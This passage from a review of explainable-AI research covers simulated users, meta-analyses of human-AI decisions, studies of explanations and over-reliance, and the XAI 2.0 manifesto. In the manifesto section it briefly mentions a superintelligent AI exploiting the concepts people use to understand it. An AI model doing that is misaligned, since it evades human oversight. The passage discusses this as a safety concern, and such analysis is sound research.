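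Reversing the AI's answer was much harder. On wine, people succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules. An unfaithful explanation was probably part of the problem. When simulated users moved a fact across a threshold in the wine tree, they reversed the tree's answer 61 per cent of the time but the AI's answer only 33 per cent. A person could therefore use the tree properly and still fail. Simulated users did better when they went well past the threshold, which would be useful advice for real users. CoXAM attributes about 43 per cent of the attempts with rules to repeating an earlier change, the least successful strategy.

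CoXAM reproduced the groups' average accuracy well for predictions (a correlation of .91) and less well for reversals (.72). Its fit to individuals' predictions was more modest. On the same kind of penalised score, where lower is better, CoXAM got between 48.8 and 54.1, while tossing a coin for all 40 predictions would get 55.5. CoXAM beat most of the rival models, but they were easy to beat, since 13 of their 14 scores were no better than the coin toss. For mushrooms with rules, a model that followed the tree and made occasional random errors did better than CoXAM, with a score of 47.1.

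The tutorial on weights may also have taught participants one of the strategies the study was meant to discover. It suggested, as a "possible shortcut", focusing on the facts that usually contribute most and seeing whether their values are very high or low, which is close to going by feel.

### Differences between people and settings

CoAX and CoXAM use a few numbers to represent differences between people, such as how quickly someone forgets. They leave out education, interest in the subject and how much the outcome matters to the person. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined these factors in a survey of 698 people in the United States. Each person read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical risk or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it.

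Overall, people preferred the "complete" explanation, which listed all the causes, even though they found it harder to pick out the important information. This fits poorly with Miller's view that good explanations are selective and contrastive. But for the refused loan, people preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, they liked a comparison with the user's normal journey about as much as the complete list.

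Participants may have been responding to the facts an explanation mentioned rather than to its type. Each type had only one wording per scenario, and the loan counterfactual mentioned employment and annual income. When participants gave reasons for their rankings, they often said these two facts decide a loan. A counterfactual about the applicant's postcode might have been much less popular.

Personal differences had small effects. People with more education found the complete explanation more understandable, and people who described themselves as rational decision-makers were slightly more motivated to look into the decision. The published links between personal traits, decision styles and motivation are mostly about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no relationship. People disagreed more clearly in their written comments, where 14 disliked being compared with others and 17 liked comparisons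 with people similar to themselves.

Ahn and colleagues' survey, conducted in 2022, measured only opinions. It shows that preferences vary with the setting, but not that understanding does. The reversal between wine and mushrooms in the CoXAM study is better evidence about understanding because it comes from people's actual predictions.

### From average answers to one person's reasoning

A model can match a group's average without describing anyone in it. If a group gets 70 per cent of its predictions right, each member may be right 70 per cent of the time, or two-fifths may understand the AI perfectly while the rest guess and are right half the time. CoAX and CoXAM improve on accounts of the average alone, such as the similarity theory of heatmaps, because the researchers fitted them to individuals. But 18 yes-or-no answers are very little evidence for choosing among several strategies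 and setting three parameters.

Different strategies also often give the same answer. An officer who adds the bars and one who remembers similar incomes will both predict "lend" for an applicant with a high income, no debt and 20 years in her job. Researchers could distinguish the two strategies by choosing cases where their answers differ, like the one worked through above, and asking some participants to think aloud. They could also simulate users with known strategies and check whether the fitting procedure identifies those strategies. Neither paper reports such a check.

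The published CoAX parameters do not help describe individuals either. The researchers allowed α to range from 1 to 40, so its standard deviation cannot exceed about 20, but they report standard deviations of 32 to 35.

Simulated users could still save time by ruling out poor designs. Bin Rawshan and colleagues do not propose replacing real participants with either CoXAM or CoAX. A simulated user can make only the mistakes its designers built in, so it won't reveal new ways of misreading a new chart. The strategies in both models came from students in their early twenties, and the parameters came from people who had passed a screening test that a third to nearly half of those who took it failed. A loan officer in her fifties, or an applicant who has never seen this kind of bar chart, may reason differently.

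A developer who adjusts an explanation until simulated users do well may also end up exploiting flaws in the simulation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues object to simulating users with a large language model alone, because it can imitate people's answers without showing the steps that led to them. They suggest using a language model only to choose among strategies that the cognitive model then carries out. Either way, the simulated task is predicting the AI's answer, and someone who can do that may still make poor decisions with the AI's help. A bank could reasonably use CoXAM to narrow ten designs to two, but would then need to test those two with its own loan officers.

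## Effects of explanations on people's decisions

Understanding the bank's AI is useful to a loan officer mainly if it helps her make better decisions. The fourth premise of the argument for explanations that follow the stages of perception assumes that understanding does help. Researchers can test part of this premise by comparing people who see only an AI's answer with people who see the same answer and an explanation, but many studies make a different comparison.

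In an invented example, loan officers decide 60 per cent of applications correctly on their own, 70 per cent with the AI's answers, and 70 per cent with its answers and explanations. The AI alone gets 75 per cent right. A study that compared only the first and third groups would report a ten-point gain from explainable AI, although the explanations added nothing and the bank would have done better to let the AI decide. The officers lost the other five points through some mixture of over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (overruling it when it is right).

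### Pooled results

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) was an early study to compare seeing an AI's answer alone with seeing the answer and an explanation. Seeing the answer tended to improve people's accuracy, but the study found no conclusive evidence that an explanation improved it further. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change it.

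Schemmer and colleagues pooled the early experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, the meta-analysis covered 44 studies from nine papers and found that explanations worked better with text than with tables of data, such as a loan file.

In a larger meta-analysis two years later, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

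| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. One set of experiments in the collection shows how much this depends on people's own ability. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues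 suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, nor did whether it showed the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give both topics less attention. That suggestion goes a little too far, because results varied greatly between experiments and, as they acknowledge, there were too few studies to detect whether explanations help only under particular conditions.

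A later re-analysis of the same data suggests that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked which experiments told people the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, from 148 results). With both, the estimate was +0.30, from 24 results.

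The interval for the second figure runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the combination may have had no advantage. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways. The figure of −0.31 compares people who had explanations with the better partner working alone, not with people who saw only the AI's answer, so it does not show that explanations did harm.

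*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a preregistered systematic review presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is the widest search so far. It screened 26,290 records and included 229 papers on experiments with people. It reports only preliminary findings, with no pooled effect size, and concludes that it is not yet possible to say whether explainable AI works in general or which explanations work across different settings. It also found that studies often test members of the public on tasks that require expertise.

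### An experiment with loan applications

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the bank example. In it, 288 people, few of whom had lending experience, accepted or rejected eight loan applications from a public dataset. A decision counted as correct if it matched the outcome in the dataset.

One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's answer, its confidence in that answer and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: three similar applicants, a SHAP bar chart, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals. Everyone first practised on eight other applications and learned the correct answer after each.

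Cau and Spano expected the bar chart to produce the best decisions, but found no significant difference in accuracy. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they set a strict significance threshold of p < .01. Neither the bar chart (p = .035) nor the counterfactuals (p = .015) met it.

Their abstract nevertheless credits counterfactuals with improving accuracy. This claim depends on a later, exploratory analysis that separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. According to the abstract, people with counterfactuals relied more on the AI when it was right. Read in the usual way, the published coefficients suggest instead that counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong. There were only two possible decisions, so relying more on a correct AI would have meant deciding correctly more often. The coefficients for accuracy show almost no gain on the loans the AI got right.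 On those it got wrong, people with counterfactuals had about 2.4 times the odds of deciding correctly, compared with people who had no AI.

If this reading is correct, counterfactual explanations did better than stated in the abstract, because they helped people when the AI was wrong. But each person saw only three wrong answers, and a fair test of the explanations would use people who saw the AI's answers without explanations as the baseline.

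People also rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the bar chart. If the exploratory result holds up, the counterfactuals may nevertheless have helped them most, which would be hard to reconcile with the premise that understanding leads to better decisions. However, such ratings may not reflect actual understanding.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. When confidence was high, people's odds of agreeing with the AI were about 3.4 times as great as when it was low, and they found the decision easier. But the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence applications, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones, because Cau and Spano had deliberately included many of its mistakes.

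The researchers also measured need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. People with a high score were no more accurate than the others and did not find the task easier, although they might be expected to study the explanations and benefit more. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as the most important information, then the explanation, then the AI's answer with its confidence and accuracy.

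### Lay readers of radiology reports

Explanations did better in an experiment by Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*. They recruited 4,302 online workers in 2019 and gave each a sentence from a radiology report, such as "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two small bones in the ear). The worker had to say whether it described something normal or abnormal. Some had no help, some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw the words the AI had based its answer on, such as "clear" for a normal result. Three people judged each sentence in each condition, and the researchers used the majority answer.

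Explanations made no significant difference to sentences that unaided readers got right. They helped with the sentences that unaided readers got wrong.

| Sentences that unaided readers got wrong | Correct with the AI's answer only | Correct with the answer and the words |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| The AI was wrong | 25% | 50% |

The second row is more interesting because the explanation helped people reject a wrong answer they would probably have given themselves. Genc and colleagues noticed that the AI sometimes based such answers on irrelevant words. For instance, it treated "canal" and "left" as signs of an abnormality, which even a reader without medical training would find odd.

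This row is also the less certain of the two. Unaided readers were wrong in only 184 of the 1,048 sets of answers, and the AI was right about four times in five, so the comparison is probably based on about 40 sets. The unaided readers were different people from those who saw the AI, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

According to the abstract, explanations help more when the AI's confidence is high, but the results table shows a significant benefit at low confidence and almost none at high confidence. The table's result is more plausible because the AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, which leaves a careful reader more errors to correct.

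### Explanations written by language models

A language model's written explanation is easier to read than a bar chart, though it may be unfaithful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in three experiments with university students. The results depended heavily on the task.

The first two experiments used visual puzzles, in which the solver chooses the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by the older language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a different network.

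| | Before the AI's answer | After the answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without making students more confident, while the explanation made them more confident without improving accuracy.

In the second experiment, 100 students were split into five groups of 20, and each student solved ten puzzles. One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. All four groups with an AI did far better than the group without one, but none of the four did significantly better than another.

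Cohen and colleagues also calculated an error recovery rate, the share of wrong AI answers that a student rejected in favour of the correct one. It was 16.2 per cent with the written explanation and 37.5 per cent with the probabilities. The differences in error recovery were not statistically significant (p = .055), so they are not strong evidence that fluent explanations hide mistakes. Even a significant difference might not have come from the explanations, because the two groups saw answers from different AI systems to separately chosen puzzles.

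The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Eighty students answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six of them.

| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
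| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the model's own explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. About two-thirds of their advantage over the answer-only group came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, and the rest from catching more of its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in error recovery, but they print the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.

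Written explanations may suit verbal questions better than visual ones. The instructions to the models may also have mattered. The researchers asked Claude to defend its best choice for the puzzles, but asked ChatGPT to comment on all four options for the LSAT questions. Students could therefore read a sentence or two about the correct answer even when ChatGPT had chosen another, which would make mistakes easier to notice. A researcher could test this by giving one group all four comments and another only the comment on the chosen option.

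Layout may affect whether people notice mistakes in a longer piece of reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to check worked solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. (This is Jaewoo Lim, not RexNet's Brian Lim.) Some solutions contained one planted error. A false alarm means reporting an error in a correct solution.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms |
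|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then this case | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

People located far more errors in plain steps than in the format they liked best. But when they rated each solution separately, they judged plain steps the most reliable and the easiest to understand, so not all of their opinions were misleading.

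Each person checked only one solution in each format, and the main results are reported without significance tests. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two of the six formats. Even so, the gap between 95.5 and 57.1 per cent is large.

Language models can also explain other systems' explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write captions for heatmaps, SHAP charts and similar displays, then showed seven of the displays to 128 people with and without the captions. On five-point scales, captions raised people's rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all the gain in trust was associated with the gain in self-rated understanding.

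Truss and colleagues measured only these perceptions. Participants did not make decisions or answer questions about the model, so the study does not show whether the captions helped anyone understand it. The captions may also have won trust by advertising improvements in accuracy. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention such improvements where it could, and the caption for a heatmap of a circuit board included the claim that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent.

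Many studies of trust are limited because they measure it only by asking people about it. This was true of 73 per cent of the 33 studies reviewed in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026). Only 6 per cent relied on behaviour alone.

### Why people follow wrong advice

One proposed mechanism is that people take the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A loan officer may assume that a system is competent because it gives detailed grounds for a refusal, without examining those grounds. The XAI 2.0 manifesto discusses a related danger, which it calls the "white-box paradox". The results from the visual puzzles fit this pattern, since confidence rose when an explanation appeared but accuracy did not.

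Psychologists would expect such confidence to discourage checking. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) describes research on the "feeling of rightness", an immediate sense that an answer is correct. The stronger the feeling, the less time people spend thinking and the less likely they are to change their minds, so a strong feeling probably leads them to rely on the AI too much.

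Fluent writing may make an AI seem more competent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the models' arguments were longer and more complex than the human ones, which probably helped them persuade people. The models became less persuasive during the experiment, perhaps because people grew used to their style. These arguments were written to persuade, so explanations may work differently. A direct test would compare a real explanation with an equally long and fluent one that contained no relevant information. If people trusted the AI equally with both, the explanation's content could not be the reason for their trust.

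Another mechanism is the effort that checking takes. An officer who doubts an income figure can look at the payslip in a few seconds, but she might need an hour to find out whether the employer exists. Lim, Shin and Hong cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify an AI's answer only when this takes little enough effort. On this account, people who accept an answer unchecked may have judged that avoiding a mistake isn't worth the effort, rather than being naive, particularly in an experiment that pays a few pence for each correct answer. A good explanation would make checking easier. Plain steps may do this by letting the reader check them one at a time, and a separate plan may do it by giving her two things to compare.

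Making the AI's answer easy to check helps only if the explanation makes an error visible, as a list of irrelevant words did in the radiology experiment. Truss and colleagues took their circuit-board example from research by Senoner and colleagues in factories and medicine, where heatmaps improved experts' performance. An inspector can look at the highlighted part and see whether it is missing or crooked. In Müller's review, too, heatmaps helped most with finding faults in the AI.

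The invented loan applicant shows how an explanation can help a loan officer catch an error in the data but not one in the model. Suppose someone typed her £1,800 debt as £18,000. The bar chart shows debt counting against her, which surprises the officer, who checks the file and finds the mistake. Now suppose the figures are correct but the model gives too much weight to years in the job. The chart accurately reports the model's −6 for job length, but the officer has no way to tell that it should have been −2.

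Explanations also help less when people already know the information in them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation improved people's ability to detect deceptive text, which they did poorly on their own. It recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack. Zhang and Lim made a similar point about RexNet, whose full set of explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

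### Remedies for over-reliance

A common remedy for over-reliance is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. It is one of the measures called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements and push people to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures can reduce over-reliance, in an experiment in which people chose ingredients for healthier meals. According to Cau and Spano, people with a high need for cognition generally did better than those with a low one, who found the task more demanding. The remedy may therefore be least effective for people who are not inclined to check the AI's answers.

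Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer can also cause under-reliance, because they may defend their first answer. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, all the students answered first. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident students switched to its answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the most confident. When the AI was right in these disagreements, students still ended up with a wrong answer more than a third of the time. No group saw the AI's answer straight away, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped overall.

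A designer could go further and leave out the AI's answer. Cau and Spano describe a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw only an explanation before making their own decision about nutrition. People with a high need for cognition learned more from this than others. A bank could show its officer the facts that most affect the model's output and let her draw her own conclusion, as one hospital doctor in the study by Wang, Yang and colleagues wanted to do.

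The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues supports giving people feedback on the right answer. In three studies with detailed records, they also found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI over time, provided they had useful signals to learn from. A bank would find such feedback hard to arrange, because it may take years to discover whether a borrower repays, and the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have. It could instead train loan officers on old loans with known outcomes. In Cau and Spano's experiment, eight practice loans with feedback were not enough to produce a clear benefit from explanations, but officers could practise on hundreds.

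Showing the AI's confidence helps only when high confidence means that the AI is more likely to be right. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw these probabilities did no better than those who saw only its choice. Genc and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a "devil's advocate" that presents a counterfactual that challenges the user's first impression, even when the AI agrees with the user.

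The remaining option is to divide the work between the person and the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task. On average, these pairings slightly outperformed the better of the two partners working alone (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

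Cohen and colleagues calculated how much such a division could improve accuracy on their visual puzzles. They used the AI's answer when it gave its first choice a probability more than ten percentage points higher than its second, and the student's answer otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent. The calculation reused answers from students who had seen the AI's probabilities, so a new experiment would have to test whether people do as well when they receive only the cases that are difficult for the AI.

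## What the XAI 2.0 agenda asks for

Given the experiments on people's decisions, researchers can try to build better explanations or look for some other way to help people use AI well. The XAI 2.0 manifesto proposes the first, and most rival proposals are some version of the second.

### Who wrote the manifesto

Luca Longo and 18 co-authors released the manifesto as a preprint in October 2023, and the journal *Information Fusion* published a revised version in February 2024. Longo, the first author, works at a Dublin laboratory that studies AI and cognitive load. His co-authors include philosophers, a specialist in law and technology, and several inventors of the methods that the group wants to repair. Wojciech Samek, for example, helped create layer-wise relevance propagation and concept relevance propagation.

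The manifesto is expert opinion, presented as a proposal open to discussion. The group wanted views from philosophy, psychology, human–computer interaction and computer science. The manifesto does not describe a vote or survey behind its list of problems, rank the problems, or define what would count as solving one.

The term "XAI 2.0" is just as loosely defined. The preprint uses it in the title and once in the introduction, as something a broader approach might bring about. The journal version by Longo and colleagues calls it "a new paradigm", but neither version explains how to tell a second-generation explanation from a first-generation one. Since the agenda includes improving LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation, the second generation would still include older methods.

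The journal version lists 28 problems. The extra one concerns distributed learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Quotations from the manifesto are best checked against the preprint, because the revision reversed the meaning of at least three sentences. For instance, the preprint describes comparing types of explanation as difficult, while the journal version calls it "not difficult".

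### The nine categories

The preprint groups its 27 problems as follows.

| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| New types of AI | Explaining generative and large language models; explaining concept-based learning algorithms |
| Current methods | Improving attribution; removing artefacts from synthesised examples; making explanations robust |
| Evaluation | Testing explanations on people; agreeing on an evaluation framework; overcoming the limits of human studies |
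| Terminology | Defining the main terms; relating XAI to trustworthiness; finding a useful account of understanding |
| Many dimensions | Combining explanation with evidence of safety and fairness; working across disciplines |
| Human-centredness | Making explanations understandable; using concepts; avoiding explanations divorced from reality; finding causes that people can act on |
| Adjustment | Adapting explanations to stakeholders, to domains and to goals |
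| Negative effects | Explanations that fail or mislead; criteria for falsifiability; abuse by malicious people; abuse by superintelligent AI |
| Society | Tracing the origins of AI-generated work; the right to be forgotten; the power imbalance between individuals and companies |

Many of these are engineering or legal problems. Longo and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network, will help explain large language models, though in 2023 it had worked mainly on small models and toy problems. For the right to be forgotten, they suggest using explanations to check that a model has unlearned someone's data. They also warn that a superintelligent AI might exploit the concepts people use to understand it. They conclude that explainability should be only one part of any safety toolkit, and that nobody should build such systems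 without strong reasons to believe that they share human values.

Artefacts are a problem for RexNet too. When a generator synthesises an example of what a network responds to, an oddity in the example may come from the generator or from what the network has learned. If one of RexNet's synthetic angry voices had a strange rasp, a listener would have difficulty telling which of the two had caused it.

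The results of attribution methods often depend on their settings, so the manifesto suggests running several methods and letting them "negotiate like in a market" until they reach a majority view. This proposal is doubtful because methods that disagree may be answering different questions. For the invented loan applicant, income was worth −10 or +30 depending on the baseline, and both figures were correct. A vote would not resolve the difference, and a compromise of +10 would answer neither question. The manifesto's alternative, a list of hypotheses with a plausibility for each, at least keeps the disagreement visible.

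### Explanations in human concepts

A first-generation heatmap highlights pixels without explaining what they mean, and Longo and colleagues complain that researchers often supply their own interpretation. Suppose a model classifies an image as "human" and the heatmap roughly covers the person's face. An engineer may report that the model recognised a face, but it could have used the face's shape, the skin colour, the mouth, or some mixture of these. If it used skin colour, it will probably fail on some people.

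The XAI 2.0 agenda favors explanations in terms such as "the shape of whiskers", which means more to most people than a set of pixels. It also suggests letting users define their own concepts and arranging concepts in a hierarchy so that readers can choose the level of detail. The payslip checker could then report "layout" to a busy loan officer and "letter spacing" to a fraud investigator.

Experiments since then give the general idea modest support. In the 2026 email study by Bogani and colleagues, concepts seemed to help people when the model was wrong, although the overall gain over seeing only the model's answer was not significant. User-defined concepts look less promising, because a model did worse with concepts that people had chosen in earlier research cited by Furby and colleagues. Neither study tested a hierarchy.

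The manifesto also describes a limit to this approach, which it calls "reality drift". As AI systems become more capable, they may rely on concepts that nobody can convey to a person. An explanation in familiar terms would then sound plausible but describe the system less and less accurately. Longo and colleagues consider inventing new concepts that people and machines could share, but doubt this would work because the two store and process information so differently. If they are right, the demands for human concepts and for faithfulness will increasingly conflict.

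### What counts as understanding

First-generation XAI researchers often judged for themselves whether an explanation was understandable. The manifesto calls for an account of what understanding is and reports that philosophers disagree about whether a false explanation can provide understanding.

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant and tells her that its model adds one point for every £1,000 of income, when the effect actually levels off above £80,000. On the strictest view, she doesn't understand why she was rejected, because only true explanations give understanding. On the most permissive view, she may understand it well enough, because the simplification gives her the right expectations about her own case. Intermediate views hold that she can understand the decision even if some of her beliefs about it are false. The manifesto doesn't endorse any one of these views, though one of its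 authors, the philosopher Andrés Páez, argued for a pragmatic approach in 2019.

The choice affects which methods are acceptable. Someone who takes the strict view must reject any approximation that misstates the model, which would rule out much of what LIME produces. Someone who takes the permissive view must say which falsehoods are harmless and for whom, because the same sentence that serves a poorer applicant well would mislead one earning £90,000.

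Longo and colleagues also distinguish three things a person might understand: why the model produced a particular output, how the model works as a whole, and which inputs tend to go with which outputs. They call the last functional understanding and think it may be enough for most users in many situations.

Forward simulation mainly tests functional understanding, and the CoXAM experiments of 2026 suggest that this understanding involves more than one ability. People who had studied a wine model's weights predicted its answers fairly well, but failed more than half the time when asked to reverse an answer by changing one fact. The two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half the predictions right but offers no such advantage in reversing an answer. Still, a refused applicant needs to know how to reverse the model's answer more than how to predict it.

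The manifesto's proposed remedy, taken from psychology, is to define explainability as a set of parts and measure each one separately, as psychologists do with intelligence and cognitive load. Measuring even one part takes a lot of work. Abdul and colleagues tried to count the cognitive load of a chart, but their count left most of the variation in reading times unexplained.

### Different readers, settings and goals

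A first-generation method typically gives everyone the same output, so a refused loan applicant, the loan officer and the regulator all get the same SHAP chart. Longo and colleagues want an explanation's content and format to change with the reader, setting and purpose. A data scientist trying to improve the model could see its technical details and error rates, a regulator could see measures of fairness, and the applicant could get a plain reason for the refusal. They also want people to be able to refine an explanation by interacting with it.

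Recent work gives clearer support for adapting explanations to the task than to the user's personality. In the survey by Ahn and colleagues, people's preferences changed with the situation, while education and decision-making style had small effects. In the CoXAM study, weights worked better for the wine data and rules for the mushroom data, at least under some conditions. A designer who tailored the format only to the user might therefore choose the wrong one.

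Neither study compared people in different roles, such as a regulator and an applicant looking at the same loan model. Experts seem to need different explanations from laypeople in some cases. The radiologists, for example, benefited from finer heatmaps. But a bank designing explanations for several roles would still have to rely mostly on judgement.

### Testing explanations on people

The best-known figure in the manifesto by Longo and colleagues comes from a 2021 survey of work on methods for generating counterfactual explanations, in which only 36 of 127 works (28 per cent) included an evaluation with people. In 2017, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg scanned their workshop reading list and found that four of the 14 papers with something to evaluate (29 per cent) had tested it on people. The two samples are too different for a strict comparison, but they show no sign of progress between 2017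 and 2021.

The survey also found that 7 per cent tested alternative approaches. The manifesto is unclear about whether this means 7 per cent of all 127 works (about nine) or of the 36 (two or three). Either way, very few researchers had tested whether their counterfactuals were better than other researchers'.

Longo and colleagues also criticize existing user studies for unrepresentative samples, results that other teams cannot reproduce, and inappropriate statistics. They call for a standard procedure that covers every step from hypothesis to analysis, and for measures that work across studies.

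Researchers have since produced more studies but not the common standard. The preregistered review presented at NeurIPS in 2025 still could not determine which explanations work across settings. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, analysed recent conference papers and surveyed people who work on explanations. It found that researchers still do not define the problem clearly or specify in enough detail what an evaluation should show. Developers often generate explanations, then discard them without acting on them. Much the same complaints appeared in the manifesto three years earlier.

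The manifesto also suggests adding virtual participants to address small and unrepresentative samples. CoAX and CoXAM come closest to a serious attempt at this. Their simulated users can reproduce some group averages, but the strategies they use came from young students, so they do not solve the problem of unrepresentative samples.

### Explanations that someone can prove wrong

A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper treated falsifiability as the defining feature of empirical science, and Longo and colleagues want to apply it to explanations.

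The manifesto's concern is accountability. If the payslip checker wrongly calls a payslip forged and gives the quality of the scan as the reason, the bank may discipline the clerk who scanned it. She can defend herself only if there is a way to show that the explanation is wrong. The manifesto describes a more deliberate abuse, in which an employer uses a discriminatory model to reject job applicants and hides the discrimination behind barely plausible explanations.

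A first-generation heatmap often makes no claim definite enough to be proved wrong. If it marks a smudge that turns out to be irrelevant, its defenders can reply that the model was also using something nearby. A sharper explanation would make a testable claim, such as "the model called this payslip forged because of the letter spacing, and with standard spacing it would have passed". Anyone with access to the model could check this by correcting the spacing and running the model again.

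Counterfactual explanations therefore come closest to meeting the demand, if an outsider can run the model. Other kinds of explanation can fail such tests too. The wine tree in the CoXAM study implied which changes would reverse the AI's answer, and it was often wrong. Similarly, the tests that Elisha and colleagues proposed in 2026 can show that a heatmap meant to separate "husky" from "shih-tzu" fails to do so.

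None of this supplies the criteria that Longo and colleagues ask for in the manifesto. Any simplification will fail some test, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in asking for degrees of faithfulness. A regulator would have to decide how often an explanation may be wrong before the bank has to withdraw it, and the limit should presumably be stricter for a loan than for a film recommendation. Longo and colleagues refer to the philosophy of science for guidance, but Popper's idea cannot be used to set that limit.

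### The white-box paradox

The white-box paradox is that explaining a system's output can make people's decisions worse. Longo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In one, the AI is right, but its explanation is wrong, irrelevant or unclear, so the user rejects good advice. In the other, which they consider worse, the AI is wrong and the user accepts the mistake because the explanation is persuasive. If the payslip checker labels a genuine payslip as forged and its explanation about the letter spacing is convincing, the loan officer may refuse an honest applicant she would otherwise have accepted.

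First-generation designers tended to assume that an explanation would help or at worst do nothing. The manifesto traces this to an "oracular" idea of AI support, in which the machine gives an answer that may be right or wrong, and the explanation helps people decide whether to believe it.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the paradox can happen but is not the rule. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate on visual puzzles, yet helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes on law-school questions. Lay readers of radiology reports were also better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers when they could see the words those answers were based on.

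Longo and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to identify where explanations fail and withhold them there, which they think may be right for some work in radiology. A hospital could do this for whole types of case after a trial, but not case by case, because a system that could detect its own misleading explanations would have to identify which of its answers were wrong, and could then correct those answers.

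The second remedy is to present explanations for several possible answers, including contradictory ones, and let the person decide. The manifesto compares this to a trial, where opposing sides present evidence to an impartial judge. It calls such explanations "perorative", after the closing speech in which an advocate sums up a case.

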